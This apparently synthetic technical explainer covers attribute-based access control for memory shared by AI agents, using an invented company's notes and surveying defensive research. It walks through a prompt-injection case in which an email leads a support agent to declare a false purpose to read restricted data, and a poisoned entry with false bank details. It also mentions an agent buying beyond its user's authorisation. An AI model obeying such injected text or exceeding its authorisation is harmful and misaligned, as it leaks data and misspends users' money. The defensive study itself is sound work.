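# Attribute-based access control for memory shared by AI agents, and its protection against poisoning

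## Memory shared by several agents, and how attribute-based access control works

Attribute-based access control (ABAC) decides who may do what with stored information by applying rules to attributes of the requester, the item, the operation and the circumstances of the request. This means nobody has to list in advance every user who may open each file. ABAC is much older than AI agents, but researchers and cloud companies now apply it to shared memory, a store outside the model that several agents write to and read text from while they work. An agent using such a store may receive information it has no right to, or act on information that somebody planted. ABAC can help with both problems, but far more directly with the first.

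### Agents, contexts and shared memory

An agent is a program that uses a large language model to take actions as well as produce text. According to Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, a chatbot produces text, while an agent may also search documents, call a tool, send an email, update a memory or hand part of its task to another agent. The model retains nothing between calls, so for each call the program assembles a context, which is all the text the model receives, including instructions, the task, tool results and whatever the program has fetched from storage.

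The Agentic AI Foundation's overview *Agent memory* defines memory as information or execution state that outlasts a single model call and can reach the agent later. When several agents share a store, a note that one agent writes on Monday can end up in another's context on Thursday.

The example throughout is a small invented company. It runs a support agent that answers customers, a billing agent that handles invoices, a research agent that reads the web, and a payments agent that transfers money to suppliers. The example uses three entries from their shared memory. E1 is a confidential note about a customer's payment dispute. E2 is a public note about a product. E3 is a note the research agent made from a web page, and it gives supposedly new bank details for one of the suppliers.

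Most memories of this kind find entries by meaning. When an agent writes an entry, an embedding model turns the text into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The store keeps the vector beside the text. When an agent needs something, its query goes through the same embedding model, and the store compares the query vector **q** with the vector **e** of each entry, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them:

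sim(**q**, **e**) = (**q** · **e**) / (‖**q**‖ ‖**e**‖)

The store returns the few entries with the highest scores, and the program pastes their text into the context. (Large stores use an index that finds the nearest vectors approximately, without computing every score.)

The formula has terms for the query and the entry but none for the requester. If the support agent and the billing agent send the same question about a disputed charge, they get the same entries back, and E1 will probably come first for both because it is the best match. Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) make this point about conventional vector search in general in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, using the example of a support agent that retrieves billing notes meant only for finance agents. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes a similar failure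 in an office, where a search returns text from a restricted file on salaries because the pipeline never checked the user's permissions against the file's access list.

The evidence so far on how often this happens in practice comes from constructed tests. *Authorization Before Context* (Liu, 2026) uses a synthetic set of cases in which some facts were relevant to the query but off limits to the people currently in the conversation. Memory that was not restricted by audience put those facts into the context "by construction", in Liu's words, so the result mostly restates the formula. *GateMem* (2026) is a harder and more informative test. It has 91 long episodes with several parties and 2,218 hidden checkpoints, set in medical, office, education and household situations, and scores usefulness, access control and forgetting together. Retrieval-based memories were cheaper in some settings,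 but they still disclosed information to parties who had no right to it.

Liu requires that a forbidden fact be absent from the context before the model runs. This is stricter and easier to check than leaving E1 in the support agent's context and instructing the model not to reveal it, because secrecy would then depend on the model following that instruction every time, however it is questioned. Access control on shared memory therefore has to filter the search results before they enter the context.

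### What an entry has to record

A rule can only test what somebody has written down. A bare pair of text and vector gives it nothing to work with, so a governed memory stores metadata alongside. Margalit and colleagues define a write as a tuple

w = (a, c, s, t, p)

with the writing agent a, the content c, the scope s (who may see it), the time t and the provenance p, meaning the record of where the content came from. Retrieval in their model is likewise a function of the query, the requesting agent, the governing rules and the conditions on time, r = f(q, a, g, t), and the requester has finally become an argument. Tripathi and colleagues govern memory access by classification, scope, purpose and retention. Classification is a label for how sensitive an entry is, and purpose is the task for which an agent requests it. For the company, six fields are enough:

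| Field | E1 | E2 | E3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Customer disputes the March charge; finance suspects fraud | The standard plan covers ten user accounts | Supplier's new bank details, with account number |
| Writer | Billing agent | Support agent | Research agent |
| Classification | Confidential | Public | Internal |
| Allowed purposes | Resolve a dispute | Any | Check a supplier; pay a supplier |
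| Sources | Invoice system, customer's letter | Product manual | A web page |
| Time | 3 March | 10 January | 12 March |

The allowed purposes restrict access to E1 further than its classification does. An agent that may generally read confidential billing data still may not read this note while drafting a newsletter. Ordinary reading rules do not use the sources field, but it contains the only sign in the table that something might be wrong with E3.

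### Confidentiality and integrity

Security engineers distinguish confidentiality from integrity. Confidentiality means that information reaches only those entitled to it, so a leak is a failure of confidentiality. Integrity means that nobody has created or altered information without being entitled to do so. In a shared memory, the integrity failure to worry about is context poisoning, in which an attacker plants false or malicious content where an agent will later read it as trusted context.

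E1 is a risk to confidentiality, and E3 is a risk to integrity. If E1 reaches the support agent's context, the company has a leak, even though everything in the note is true. The payments agent should know where suppliers bank, so E3 appearing in its context is not a leak, but the company could lose money if the agent acts on it. Confidentiality depends on who reads an entry, while integrity depends first on who wrote it and what they were reading at the time. Some designs give each piece of information a separate label for each property. Margalit and colleagues cite one such design, Fides, a formal model of information flow for agents.

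The same authors offer a precise definition of the confidentiality half. Retrieval is sound when

w ∈ r ⟹ auth(a, s, G)

that is, when an entry w appears in the result r only if the requesting agent a is entitled, under the governance rules G, to see entries with scope s. A leak, for them, is a violation of this condition. The definition covers entries that an agent retrieves directly. Information can also escape through a summary that another agent wrote from E1, which is a leak too, and the condition catches it only if the summary itself carries the right scope. No comparably short formula exists for integrity, because whether E3 is poison depends on the world outside the store.

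### The ABAC model

The standard definition of attribute-based access control (ABAC) comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014). Under this definition, ABAC grants or denies a subject's request to perform an operation on an object by applying a policy to the subject's attributes, the object's attributes and environment conditions. An attribute is a name-value pair, such as *department = cardiology*. The guide gives the example of a hospital rule that lets all nurse practitioners in cardiology view the records of heart patients. The rule names no individual nurse or patient, so nobody has to edit it when a new nurse practitioner joins cardiology.

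The model applies to agents with little change. Hu and colleagues allowed the subject to be a "non-person entity" such as an autonomous service, though they specified that every operation by a computer is done on behalf of a person or organisation. In a shared memory, the subject is the requesting agent, the object is the memory entry, and the operation is to read, write, change or delete. Environment conditions are facts about the moment, such as the time or the current threat level. Purpose can be treated as an attribute of the subject, as Hu and colleagues do with a subject's current tasking, or as an environment condition. The decision is the same either way, provided the rule can test the purpose.

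Attribute-based access control has four functions. The policy decision point decides whether to allow an operation by applying the rules to the attributes, and the policy enforcement point then allows or blocks it. The policy information point supplies the attributes. People write, test and store the rules at the policy administration point.

The distinction between decision and enforcement matters because a system can make access decisions without enforcing them. Amazon Web Services (AWS) added attribute rules to its memory service for agents on August 28, 2026 (*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory now supports fine-grained access control*, 2026). AWS's documentation, *Fine-grained access control for Memory*, describes a gateway that evaluates the rules before it forwards a request to the memory. The gateway can either enforce its decisions or evaluate and log every request without blocking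 any. AWS recommends starting with the logging mode so that a faulty rule does not cut off live traffic. This is sensible advice, but the rules don't protect the memory until the company switches to enforcement.

A similarity search can require many access decisions, unlike the nurse's request for one particular record in the hospital example. The agent's query doesn't name any entries, so nobody knows which ones need a decision until the store has ranked them. To apply the model in full, the enforcement point has to submit each candidate entry to the decision point separately and drop the refused ones before anything reaches the context. Margalit and colleagues place a policy filter directly after the search for candidates. The AWS gateway decides before the search, based on the fields of the incoming request. It can require that an agent search only the section of memory named in its login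 token, but it cannot test the classification of each record the search will find. This design therefore protects E1 only if the company has put E1 in a different section from E2.

### The decision as a formula

*Towards Harnessing the Power of LLMs for ABAC Policy Mining* (More and Sural, 2025) defines a rule as a tuple ⟨SC, OC, EC, OP⟩, which contains conditions on the subject, the object and the environment, and the operations the rule covers. A request satisfies the rule when all the conditions hold and the requested operation is in OP. Access is granted if the request satisfies at least one rule and denied otherwise, which is usually called default deny. An entry that no rule covers is therefore inaccessible, even if the rule was left out by mistake.

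Practical policy languages add prohibitions. Cedar, the open-source language in which the AWS service takes its rules, has both *permit* and *forbid* policies, and Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, explain that a forbid always overrides a permit. Write P for the set of permit rules and F for the set of forbid rules, each of them true or false for a given agent a, entry e, operation o and set of circumstances c. The decision is then

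allow(a, e, o, c) = [∃ p ∈ P : p(a, e, o, c)] ∧ ¬[∃ f ∈ F : f(a, e, o, c)]

A request is allowed only if at least one permit rule applies and no forbid rule does. The order of the rules makes no difference, and the same request under the same attributes and rules always gets the same answer. There is no such guarantee when a language model judges whether a request seems appropriate.

Default deny does not protect against errors in forbid rules. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), Cedar ignores any policy that produces an error during evaluation. This is harmless for a permit rule, because a missing permission means refusal. But suppose the company forbids agents that read the web from seeing confidential entries, and the rule tests an attribute *reads_web* that someone forgot to set for a new agent. The rule produces an error, Cedar ignores it, and any matching permit rule will give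 the agent access. Cedar's validator can catch most such mistakes in advance, if it is run, by checking rules against a declared schema.

For reading, the company can manage with a single permit rule. Order the classifications as public < internal < confidential, and give each agent a clearance, the highest classification it may read. Then

p(a, e, read, c) = [clearance(a) ≥ classification(e)] ∧ [purpose(c) ∈ purposes(e)]

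The first condition compares an attribute of the agent with an attribute of the entry, which goes slightly beyond More and Sural's tuple, whose conditions test each attribute against a fixed value. Cedar allows such comparisons; one of the sample rules by Cutler and colleagues lets a user do anything with a to-do list whose owner is that same user. The rule gives these answers:

| Agent (clearance) | Purpose of the request | E1 | E2 | E3 |
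|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support (internal) | Answer a customer | Deny | Allow | Deny |
| Billing (confidential) | Resolve a dispute | Allow | Allow | Deny |
| Billing (confidential) | Write a newsletter | Deny | Allow | Deny |
| Research (internal) | Check a supplier | Deny | Allow | Allow |
| Payments (confidential) | Pay a supplier | Deny | Allow | Allow |

The support agent no longer gets E1, however well the note matches its query. The payments agent has the clearance for E1 but still cannot read it, because paying a supplier is not one of the note's permitted purposes. The bottom right cell shows the payments agent receiving E3, the poisoned entry. That decision is correct under the rule, since clearance and purpose both fit and the rule does not check whether the text is true or what web page it came from. Preventing the transfer would require either a write rule that keeps E3 out of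 the memory or a limit on what the payments agent may do with such an entry.

### Why roles are not enough

The older and more familiar method is role-based access control (RBAC). An administrator defines roles, attaches permissions to each, and assigns users to them. The company would create a billing role with the right to read dispute notes and give it to the billing agent. This handles the first two rows of the table but not the third, because the billing agent keeps its role whatever task it is doing, so the newsletter run can fetch E1 just as the dispute run can.

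The administrator can fix this with narrower roles, one for billing agents on disputes and another for billing agents on newsletters. Four agents and six purposes can require up to 24 roles. If access also depends on which of three regions the customer lives in, the maximum rises to 72, and most of those roles have a single member. Hu and colleagues call this "role explosion". The attribute rule above remains one rule, with an added condition for the region. Hu and colleagues also point out that a role is itself an attribute, which makes RBAC a special case of ABAC. Cedar accepts both styles in one policy set.

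Roles are still easier to audit. An auditor can find out who can read E1 by looking up which roles have the permission and who holds them. Under ABAC, the answer depends on attributes and circumstances at the moment of the request, and Hu and colleagues warn that answering the auditor may require simulating a request for every known subject. A company with four agents could run the simulation in an afternoon. One with thousands of short-lived agents could not do it by hand, but it would also struggle to maintain a list of roles for them. Hu and colleagues also don't recommend ABAC for every problem, because maintaining the attributes and policies can cost more than it brings in.

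The other drawback is that attribute-based access control depends on more parties. With an access list, the owner of a file adds each name and is responsible for that choice. The formula above gives the right answer only if the agent has the clearance it presents, the entry is as sensitive as its label indicates, and the declared purpose is the real one. In most systems, a different party supplies each of these three attributes.

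## Agent identity, data classification and purpose as attributes

The company's read rule depends on the agent's clearance, the entry's classification and the purpose of the request. Each attribute needs an exact definition and an owner, meaning the person or program that sets its value.

### Identity: the agent, its user and its model

An agent's identity is the record under which the company registered it. The agent's program proves this identity by attaching a credential, such as a signed token, to every request. The memory checks the credential, finds the agent's record and reads the clearance from that record rather than from the request. The company sets the clearance at registration, and nothing the agent writes can raise it.

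Many companies run their software under service accounts, which are logins for programs, and let several programs share one. If the four agents share such an account, it needs the confidential clearance that the billing agent requires, so the research agent, which reads web pages written by strangers, gets that clearance too. Only the purpose condition then prevents the research agent from accessing E1. The log also shows one name for all four agents, so nobody can tell afterwards which of them wrote E3. Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, puts separate agent identities with explicit, bounded permissions first in a list of seven requirements, and considers service accounts with broad access insufficient.

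The agent's clearance can also differ from that of the user it acts for. When a sales trainee asks the billing agent about a disputed charge, the agent is cleared to read E1 but the trainee is not. If the memory system checks only the agent's clearance, it will return the note, and the trainee will read it in the answer. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with broad rights uses them on behalf of someone who lacks them. To prevent this, the request should also include the user's identity, and the system should require both clearances to suffice. For a scheduled task with no user present, the request should name the person or process that authorised it.

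The model's name cannot identify an agent, because all four agents may run on the same model and the billing agent may move to a different one next month. The model still belongs in the record, because a new model may behave differently under the same permissions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, lists the model among the facts to register, and a change of model or prompt among the events that can call for revoking an agent's credentials.

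The same review compares what common credentials prove. A fixed API key works for whoever holds it, so a service cannot tell the intended agent from a thief. A workload identity proves which running program made the request, but not on whose behalf. An OpenID Connect token, the kind behind many "sign in with" buttons, proves who the user is, but not that the user authorised the particular action. A company has to combine several of these. Even together, they do not show whether hidden instructions have misled an agent, because the agent still presents its own genuine credentials.

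Identity can also fail without an attacker. Tallam describes a production platform in which a gateway was supposed to confine each session to one workspace. When that step failed, the gateway fell back to a login valid everywhere, which gave the user wider access than intended. In a related fault, the call for entering a workspace reported success even though the confinement had not taken effect. The developers fixed both by making the request fail whenever the confinement fails. Both faults came from ordinary error handling, though two cases from one platform are little evidence of how common the problem is. An identity is also useless if the memory doesn't apply it. Neo4j, a database company, warns in its documentation page *Cross-agent memory sharing* that not every memory method enforces the user identifier.

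### Classification: the writer, a rule or a classifier

Something has to choose between public, internal and confidential when an agent writes an entry, and there are three candidates.

The writing agent often has the most information about the text, including the task that produced it. But it is a language model, so it can misjudge sensitivity, and text it has read can lead it to mark a confidential note public. If it overestimates sensitivity, the note is safe but colleagues who need it never find it, which is a less obvious harm. *GateMem* found a persistent tension between usefulness and access control across the memory systems it tested, so this harm deserves some weight.

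A fixed rule can derive the label from the source instead. For example, everything from the invoice system might be confidential and everything from the product manual public. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) leaves labelling to connectors, the programs that link agents to data sources. An email connector labels a private thread as private, and no agent can remove the label by declaring it gone. Such a rule is predictable, and persuasive text cannot change its result. However, it does not take content into account. If a customer types a bank card number into a feedback form that the company treats as internal, the card number is labelled internal too.

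A classifier reads the text and would probably catch the card number. *AIM* (2026) describes a shared memory service that extracts entries with a language model, classifies their privacy automatically and enforces access in the search index. A classifier's errors are harder to predict than a rule's. It may miss an unusual secret or flag a harmless number, and an attacker can word a text to mislead it. A cautious company can use the rule to set a minimum classification and allow the classifier only to raise it. A missed secret then keeps at least the label of its source, and a false alarm makes the memory less useful without exposing anything.

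### Purpose, and where the idea came from

*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) traces the idea of testing purpose in access rules to database privacy research that attached allowed and prohibited purposes to data. For example, a shop might allow customers' addresses to be used for delivery but not for marketing. The database enforced these limits through labels, conditional roles (which apply only while certain conditions hold), and query modification, which rewrites a query so that it returns only permitted data.

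Purpose is an odd attribute because it isn't visible in the request. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) cites a formal account by Tschantz, Datta and Wing that defines purpose restrictions through planning. Roughly, an action serves a purpose if it belongs to a plan for achieving it. Reading E1 can be part of a plan to resolve a dispute or to write a newsletter about difficult customers, and the read operation looks the same in both.

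The purpose therefore has to come from somewhere else. In one design, the agent declares it in a field of the request. In the other, the orchestrator, the software that receives tasks and starts agents on them, records the purpose when the task begins, and the memory looks it up there. Relying on a declared purpose was easier to justify in a conventional database, where an employee or a fixed piece of software made the declaration and somebody could be held accountable for it. An agent composes its declaration from whatever is in its context, which may include text from strangers.

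### A small policy for the company

The policy below uses the recorded purpose. It adds the user u to the earlier read rule and includes separate rules for writing, because permission to read an entry should not include permission to alter it. The company's shared memory now also contains E4, an internal list of customers who pay late. The billing agent wrote E4, and its only allowed purpose is billing.

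- **Read:** permit if clearance(a) ≥ classification(e), clearance(u) ≥ classification(e), and purpose(c) ∈ purposes(e).
- **Create:** permit if purpose(c) ∈ writes(a) and classification(e) ≥ floor(purpose(c)).
- **Change or delete:** permit if writer(e) = a and purpose(c) ∈ writes(a).
- **Relabel:** forbid if an agent tries to change the classification or allowed purposes of an existing entry.

Here writes(a) is the set of purposes for which agent a may write, and floor gives the lowest classification allowed for a new entry from such a task. The company sets the floor at confidential for disputes and at internal for checking suppliers. When an agent creates an entry, the memory service takes the writer from the credential, the time from the clock, and the allowed purposes from a table that the company maintains for each kind of task. The agent supplies the text and may propose a classification,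 but only people can relabel entries.

| Agent and user (user's clearance) | Recorded purpose | Operation | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing, for a finance clerk (confidential) | Resolve a dispute | Read E1 | Allow | Both clearances suffice and E1 allows the purpose |
| Billing, for a sales trainee (internal) | Resolve a dispute | Read E1 | Deny | The trainee's clearance is too low |
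| Research, for a finance clerk (confidential) | Resolve a dispute | Read E1 | Deny | The agent's clearance is too low |
| Support, for a support clerk (internal) | Answer a customer | Read E4, stating "purpose: billing" | Deny | The recorded purpose is not on E4's list |
| Billing, for a finance clerk (confidential) | Resolve a dispute | Create a note marked internal | Deny | Notes on disputes must be confidential |
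| Billing, for a finance clerk (confidential) | Resolve a dispute | Change the text of E2 | Deny | The support agent wrote E2 |
| Billing, for a finance clerk (confidential) | Resolve a dispute | Relabel E1 as public | Deny | The forbid rule overrides the writer's right to change E1 |
| Research, for a purchasing clerk (internal) | Check a supplier | Create E3, marked internal | Allow | The agent may write for this purpose and the label meets the floor |

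Some of these decisions may inconvenience the company. The finance clerk in the third row is entitled to see E1 and has a good reason to, but has to ask the billing agent instead. The decision in the last row is more worrying because it admits the false bank details. The create rule tests which agent is writing and for what task, and the research agent really is checking a supplier.

### When the agent states the wrong purpose

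The fourth row is where declared and recorded purposes give different answers. A support clerk asks the support agent to draft a reply to a customer's email. The email contains a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in content that a model reads while doing a task. The hidden instruction is to look up which customers pay late and give the purpose as billing. The agent complies and requests E4 with "purpose: billing".

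If the rule relies on the declaration, every condition holds: the agent and the clerk both have internal clearance, E4 is internal, and billing is on its list. The information about late payers then enters the agent's context and may end up in the draft. If the rule uses the task record, the purpose is still "answer a customer" and the memory system denies access. The false declaration can also serve as a warning, because an agent that declares a purpose other than its recorded one has either malfunctioned or read something it shouldn't have obeyed.

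The company could let agents keep declaring their purposes but restrict which ones each agent may declare. This would stop the attack on E4, because the support agent never does billing. It would not help with an agent that has several legitimate purposes. The billing agent both resolves disputes and contributes to the newsletter, so a hidden instruction could make it declare a dispute while it is working on the newsletter. Its clearance covers E1, so the memory would release E1. The support agent could not get E1 whatever purpose it declared, because its clearance is too low. Attributes from independent owners therefore give some protection when one of them is false.

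Surapani and colleagues turn this weakness into a general objection to ABAC for agents. They argue that the quality of a decision depends on trusted capture of the attributes. If the surrounding software cannot reliably supply the purpose, the sensitivity or the fact that content came from an untrusted source, the system either refuses too much or "rests on attributes produced by the very model it governs". The objection is serious because rules are meant to avoid depending on the model's judgement, and a rule that tests a purpose written by the model still depends on it.

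The natural reply is that software outside the model must supply the attributes. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGuard*, put the checks of their attribute-based system on a server separate from the agent, but moving the checks is only half of the job if the attribute values still come from the model. *DelegateGuard* also moves the source of the values. A trusted program, the adapter, turns the user's task into a grant

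G = ⟨h, p, L, O, S, d, r⟩

with the holder h, the purpose p, the data labels L that the holder may carry, the operations O, and the permitted destinations S. The number d limits how much longer the chain of delegation may grow: each delegate receives a smaller d than the agent that delegated to it, and an agent whose d is zero cannot delegate. The last item, r, records whether somebody has revoked the grant. A monitor outside the model compares every proposed action with the grant and refuses it if any part fails to match. Purposes form a hierarchy, so a worker that formats a contract summary acts within the broader purpose of summarising the contract. An agent may pass on a narrower grant but never a wider one.

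Tran-Truong and colleagues tested this with 45 attacks, which combined five office workflows, three places for the malicious instruction (a tool's output, the shared memory or a message between agents) and three kinds of violation. Two open models proposed the attacker's action in 42 and 44 of the 45 cases, so their own resistance contributed almost nothing, but the monitor blocked every one of these actions. In a separate study of 90 runs with several turns each, leakage fell from 0.844 to 0.20 while the agents still completed their tasks. Leakage did not reach zero, and Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that any monitor of this type that ignores the content and quantity of data cannot prevent leakage through a destination that is both permitted and visible to outsiders. The support agent's replies to customers are such a destination, because it has to be able to email them.

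The reply answers the objection for the attack on E4 and for others that use hidden text to try to change an attribute, but the company still has to get the adapter right. The prototype's adapter works from templates, and it doesn't interpret free-text requests or correct a template that grants too much. It therefore suits a company whose tasks come in a few fixed types better than one where people type "sort out the Miller account" and expect the assistant to work out whether they mean a dispute or a change of address.

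Some designs use a model for this translation but limit what it can do. Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, have a language model draft short-lived permissions for the current task, and a deterministic checker must approve them before any action takes effect. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* turns the user's current request into a short-lived certificate that can narrow the agent's existing permissions. A model that sees only the user's request at this stage may still misunderstand it, but the customer's email can't mislead it. For the same reason, an orchestrator that is itself a language model should fix the purpose before it reads anything from outside, or leave the job to ordinary software.

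An agent that starts with a correct purpose may still depart from it. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes a cooking assistant that buys more than its user authorised, although no outside text told it to. Formal verification or a second language model can estimate whether an agent's actions still fit its task, but doing so accurately remains an open problem, according to the paper. The intent certificate is similarly limited because it supports a decision about one action and does not prove that later uses of the returned data serve the same purpose. The memory can establish that the billing agent read E1 during a dispute task, but not that it read E1 because of the dispute.

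### Collaborative Memory: permissions as graphs

Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Memory*, a framework from the consultancy Accenture, avoid the question of purpose and rely on who is connected to what. Their system has two graphs that may change over time. One links each user to the agents that the user may invoke, and the other links each agent to the resources it may use, such as databases and tools. Every entry carries an unchangeable record of its time of creation, the user who contributed it, the agents that worked on it and the resources they used. When agent a serves user u at time t, it can read the entries

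M(u, a, t) = { m : A(m) ⊆ A(u, t) ∧ R(m) ⊆ R(a, t) }

Here A(m) is the set of agents that contributed to entry m, and A(u, t) is the set of agents that the user may invoke. R(m) is the set of resources used to create the entry, and R(a, t) is the set of resources that the current agent may use. An entry is readable if the user may invoke every agent in A(m) and the current agent may use every resource in R(m).

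In the example company, the billing agent produced E1 from the invoice system. A sales trainee who may not invoke the billing agent cannot get E1 through any agent. A finance clerk may invoke both the billing and the support agent, but can get E1 only through the billing agent, because the support agent has no access to the invoice system. The company never had to classify E1 as confidential to enforce these restrictions, which removes one opportunity for error. But if the clerk asks the billing agent to write a newsletter, both conditions hold and E1 is available, because a graph of users, agents and resources does not represent the purpose of a request.

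The formula also gives weak protection to information that came from no resource. If a customer tells the support agent something in confidence, R(m) is empty, and because the empty set is a subset of every set, every user who may invoke the support agent satisfies the read condition. Rezazadeh and colleagues handle such cases when memories are written, by keeping private entries, visible only to the user they came from, apart from shared ones. A separate write policy governs each part. In their implementation, both write policies are prompts to a language model. Under the prompt for shared memory, the model should extract generally useful knowledge and remove details specific to the user. The read condition is exact, but a model determines what text it applies to, and Rezazadeh and colleagues acknowledge that their use of language models can lead to occasional breaches of policy.

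They ran three experiments:

- Five users sent questions about 609 news articles to six specialist agents, and every user could call every agent. Accuracy stayed above 0.90 on average. When half of the questions overlapped between users, sharing memory cut calls to the underlying resources by up to 61% compared with separate memories.
- Four users with different rights worked on 200 synthetic business projects. Sharing again reduced the number of calls. The questions had no correct answers to compare against, so the experiment did not measure accuracy.
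- Five users repeated the same 100 science questions while the experimenters first granted and then revoked permissions. Accuracy rose and fell with the permissions, and users reached only the agents and resources that the graph allowed at the time.

Only the last experiment is very relevant to access control. It shows that the system follows the graph as it changes, but none of the three experiments included an agent trying to get around the graph or measured how often the write prompt let a private detail into the shared part of memory. The savings are still relevant because they show what a company would lose by giving each user a separate memory to reduce the risk of leaks.

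### SEAgent: labels on agents, tools and databases

SEAgent, which Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, built on ABAC, is concerned mainly with what agents do after reading. It assigns attributes to the parts of the system in advance:

| Part | Attribute | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Object | Local, external, physical |
| Tool | Action | Read, write, execute |
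| Tool | Sensitivity | Low, moderate, high |
| Tool, database | Privacy | General, personal |
| Tool, database, agent | Integrity | Trusted, unfiltered |

"Unfiltered" means that nobody has verified the source. Ji and colleagues treat an agent's memory as one of the databases used for retrieval. While the agents work, SEAgent draws a graph of the information flow, adding an arrow whenever a database returns text to an agent, one agent messages another or an agent calls a tool. Before a tool runs, SEAgent compares the graph with its policies. Each policy specifies a path to look for, a condition on the attributes along it and a response (allow the call, deny it or ask the user). One policy denies any call to a tool of more than low sensitivity if information from an unfiltered database has reached the calling agent, directly or through other agents. If the company labelled its memory unfiltered,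 this policy would stop the payments agent from transferring money after reading E3.

Ji and colleagues had a language model propose the labels, which people then checked. They measured the attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker achieved the intended result. On an extended version of InjecAgent, a benchmark of injected instructions, the rate against an unprotected agent ranged from 7% to 80%, depending on the type of attack. Text planted in a retrieval database was the most effective, at 50% to 80%. On AgentDojo, which simulates banking, travel and office work, the overall rate was 39%. With SEAgent, all of these rates were 0%.

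The zeros are less surprising given that the policies forbid any flow from an unverified source to a sensitive tool, and the attacks in these benchmarks need such a flow. If the labels are right, the attack fails however persuasive the text is, which is the advantage of a rule over a detector. The result gives little evidence about what happens when a label is wrong, and Ji and colleagues include the proviso "given proper labels" in their research question.

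Blocking this flow also blocks legitimate tasks that need it. On a set of everyday tasks, SEAgent wrongly blocked none of those with one or two tools and 5.13% of those with three or more. That percentage represents only two tasks, and in both the agent had consulted Wikipedia before trying to record health data or register an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, which would prevent these errors but would also mean trusting content that anyone can edit. This conflict would arise far more often at a company that pays suppliers from emailed invoices than it did in the benchmark.

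SEAgent also clears each agent's context between rounds and uses a language model to select what to carry over from earlier rounds. With this component on, average correctness was 68.29%, compared with 72.97% for the unprotected agent. For tasks with two tools, it fell from 74.39% to 50.00%. The policy checks took a few milliseconds on average.

There is less evidence for systems in which several agents work together. Ji and colleagues show a case in which an untrusted browser agent asks a trusted agent to unlock the front door, and SEAgent blocks the call because it can trace the request back to the browser agent. They had no large benchmark for such attacks. In their larger tests with several agents, they switched off the labels and policies because a language model only simulated the tools. Those tests therefore measure speed and task success, but not protection.

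Two of SEAgent's design choices matter for a company with a shared memory. First, it allows any action that no policy matches (the opposite of default deny), so a forgotten rule leaves access open. Second, it gives a database one fixed integrity label, even though the company's store holds both E2, from its own manual, and E3, from an unknown web page. If the label is "trusted", E3 is treated as trusted too. If it is "unfiltered", the payments agent cannot pay anyone after consulting the memory, even when it looked up a supplier whose details a clerk has verified.

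### Relationships and capabilities as alternatives

Relationship-based access control grants access based on links between people and things, such as ownership or membership. Tallam traces it to Zanzibar, Google's authorisation system, which stores these links as a graph. The company would record that the billing agent is assigned to case 481 and that E1 belongs to case 481, and a rule would let agents read the notes of their own cases. This is more precise than clearance, which would also let the billing agent read the notes of every dispute it was not working on. *Collaborative Memory* is close to this model, although Rezazadeh and colleagues describe its policies as inheriting the modularity of ABAC. Tallam considers relationships the best existing starting point for agents, but notes that most such systems are designed for human users and treat delegation as a fixed link, whereas an agent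 may need it for only one task. Surapani and colleagues add that a relationship can't show whether a series of steps stays within its approved purpose.

Capability-based control gives an agent capabilities, which are unforgeable references to resources combined with the right to use them in certain ways. The orchestrator could give the billing agent a capability to read E1 until the dispute closes. The billing agent could pass a narrower version to a helper, perhaps for a single read, but could not add rights. This deals well with the confused deputy problem, because an agent can use only the capabilities it has received for the task and has no general account to misuse. Surapani and colleagues warn that capabilities must be narrow, since one for "the email API" still allows far too much. They found no agent framework that enforces this discipline from the user through to the tools.

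A capability that names a single entry is hard to combine with searching by meaning, because the orchestrator would have to know that E1 is the relevant entry before anyone had searched for it. A workable capability for shared memory therefore has to describe a class of entries, such as those with a given label and purpose. The grants in *DelegateGuard* do this. Each grant is a capability whose content consists of attributes, which shows how much the approaches overlap. ABAC can also test a direct relationship by comparing an attribute of the agent with one of the entry, such as the case number. Longer chains, such as an agent assigned to a team that owns a project containing the case, are easier to follow in a graph.

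Surapani and colleagues recommend combining roles for broad entitlements, attributes for the circumstances of each call, relationships for ownership and assignment, and capabilities for whatever one agent passes to another. Larger companies will probably end up with this combination, although each added mechanism makes it harder for an administrator to predict who can read a given entry. A company with four agents could start with the attribute rules in this section and add case numbers when the billing agent begins to see disputes unrelated to its work.

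## Checking every route by which an agent can read

Suppose every attribute is correct and the company's read rule bars the support agent from reading E1, the dispute note. The agent can still read the note if the memory has another read route that does not apply the rule. For example, the billing agent might mention E1's identifier in a message, and the support agent could then request the entry by that identifier instead of searching for it.

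### Complete mediation

Security engineers call the requirement that every access passes the same check complete mediation. In a shared memory, it applies to every route by which stored text can get into a context. Using the decision formula *allow* from the ABAC model, the requirement is that for every route ρ

result_ρ(a, c) ⊆ { e : allow(a, e, read, c) }

where the left side is the set of entries that the route returns to agent a in circumstances c. A single route that breaks this condition defeats the rule, because an agent, or whoever is manipulating it, can use that route.

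*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026) proves that no forbidden entry enters the context if identities, labels and the decision code are correct and mediation is complete, meaning that every path from memory to context runs the check against one snapshot of the permissions. It also proves that the check never refuses a permitted entry, so an exhaustive search returns every matching entry that the requester may see. The first guarantee fails if a developer adds a new read function and forgets to include the check.

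A shared memory can easily have six routes:

| Route | How E1 could escape | What the memory has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Search | The note is the best match for a question about a dispute | Every candidate entry |
| Fetch by identifier | The agent has seen E1's identifier in a message or a log | The same attributes as in a search |
| Graph traversal | A readable entry links to E1 as one of its sources | Every entry along the path |
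| Aggregate | The agent asks how many fraud notes exist about this customer | Every entry that would count towards the answer |
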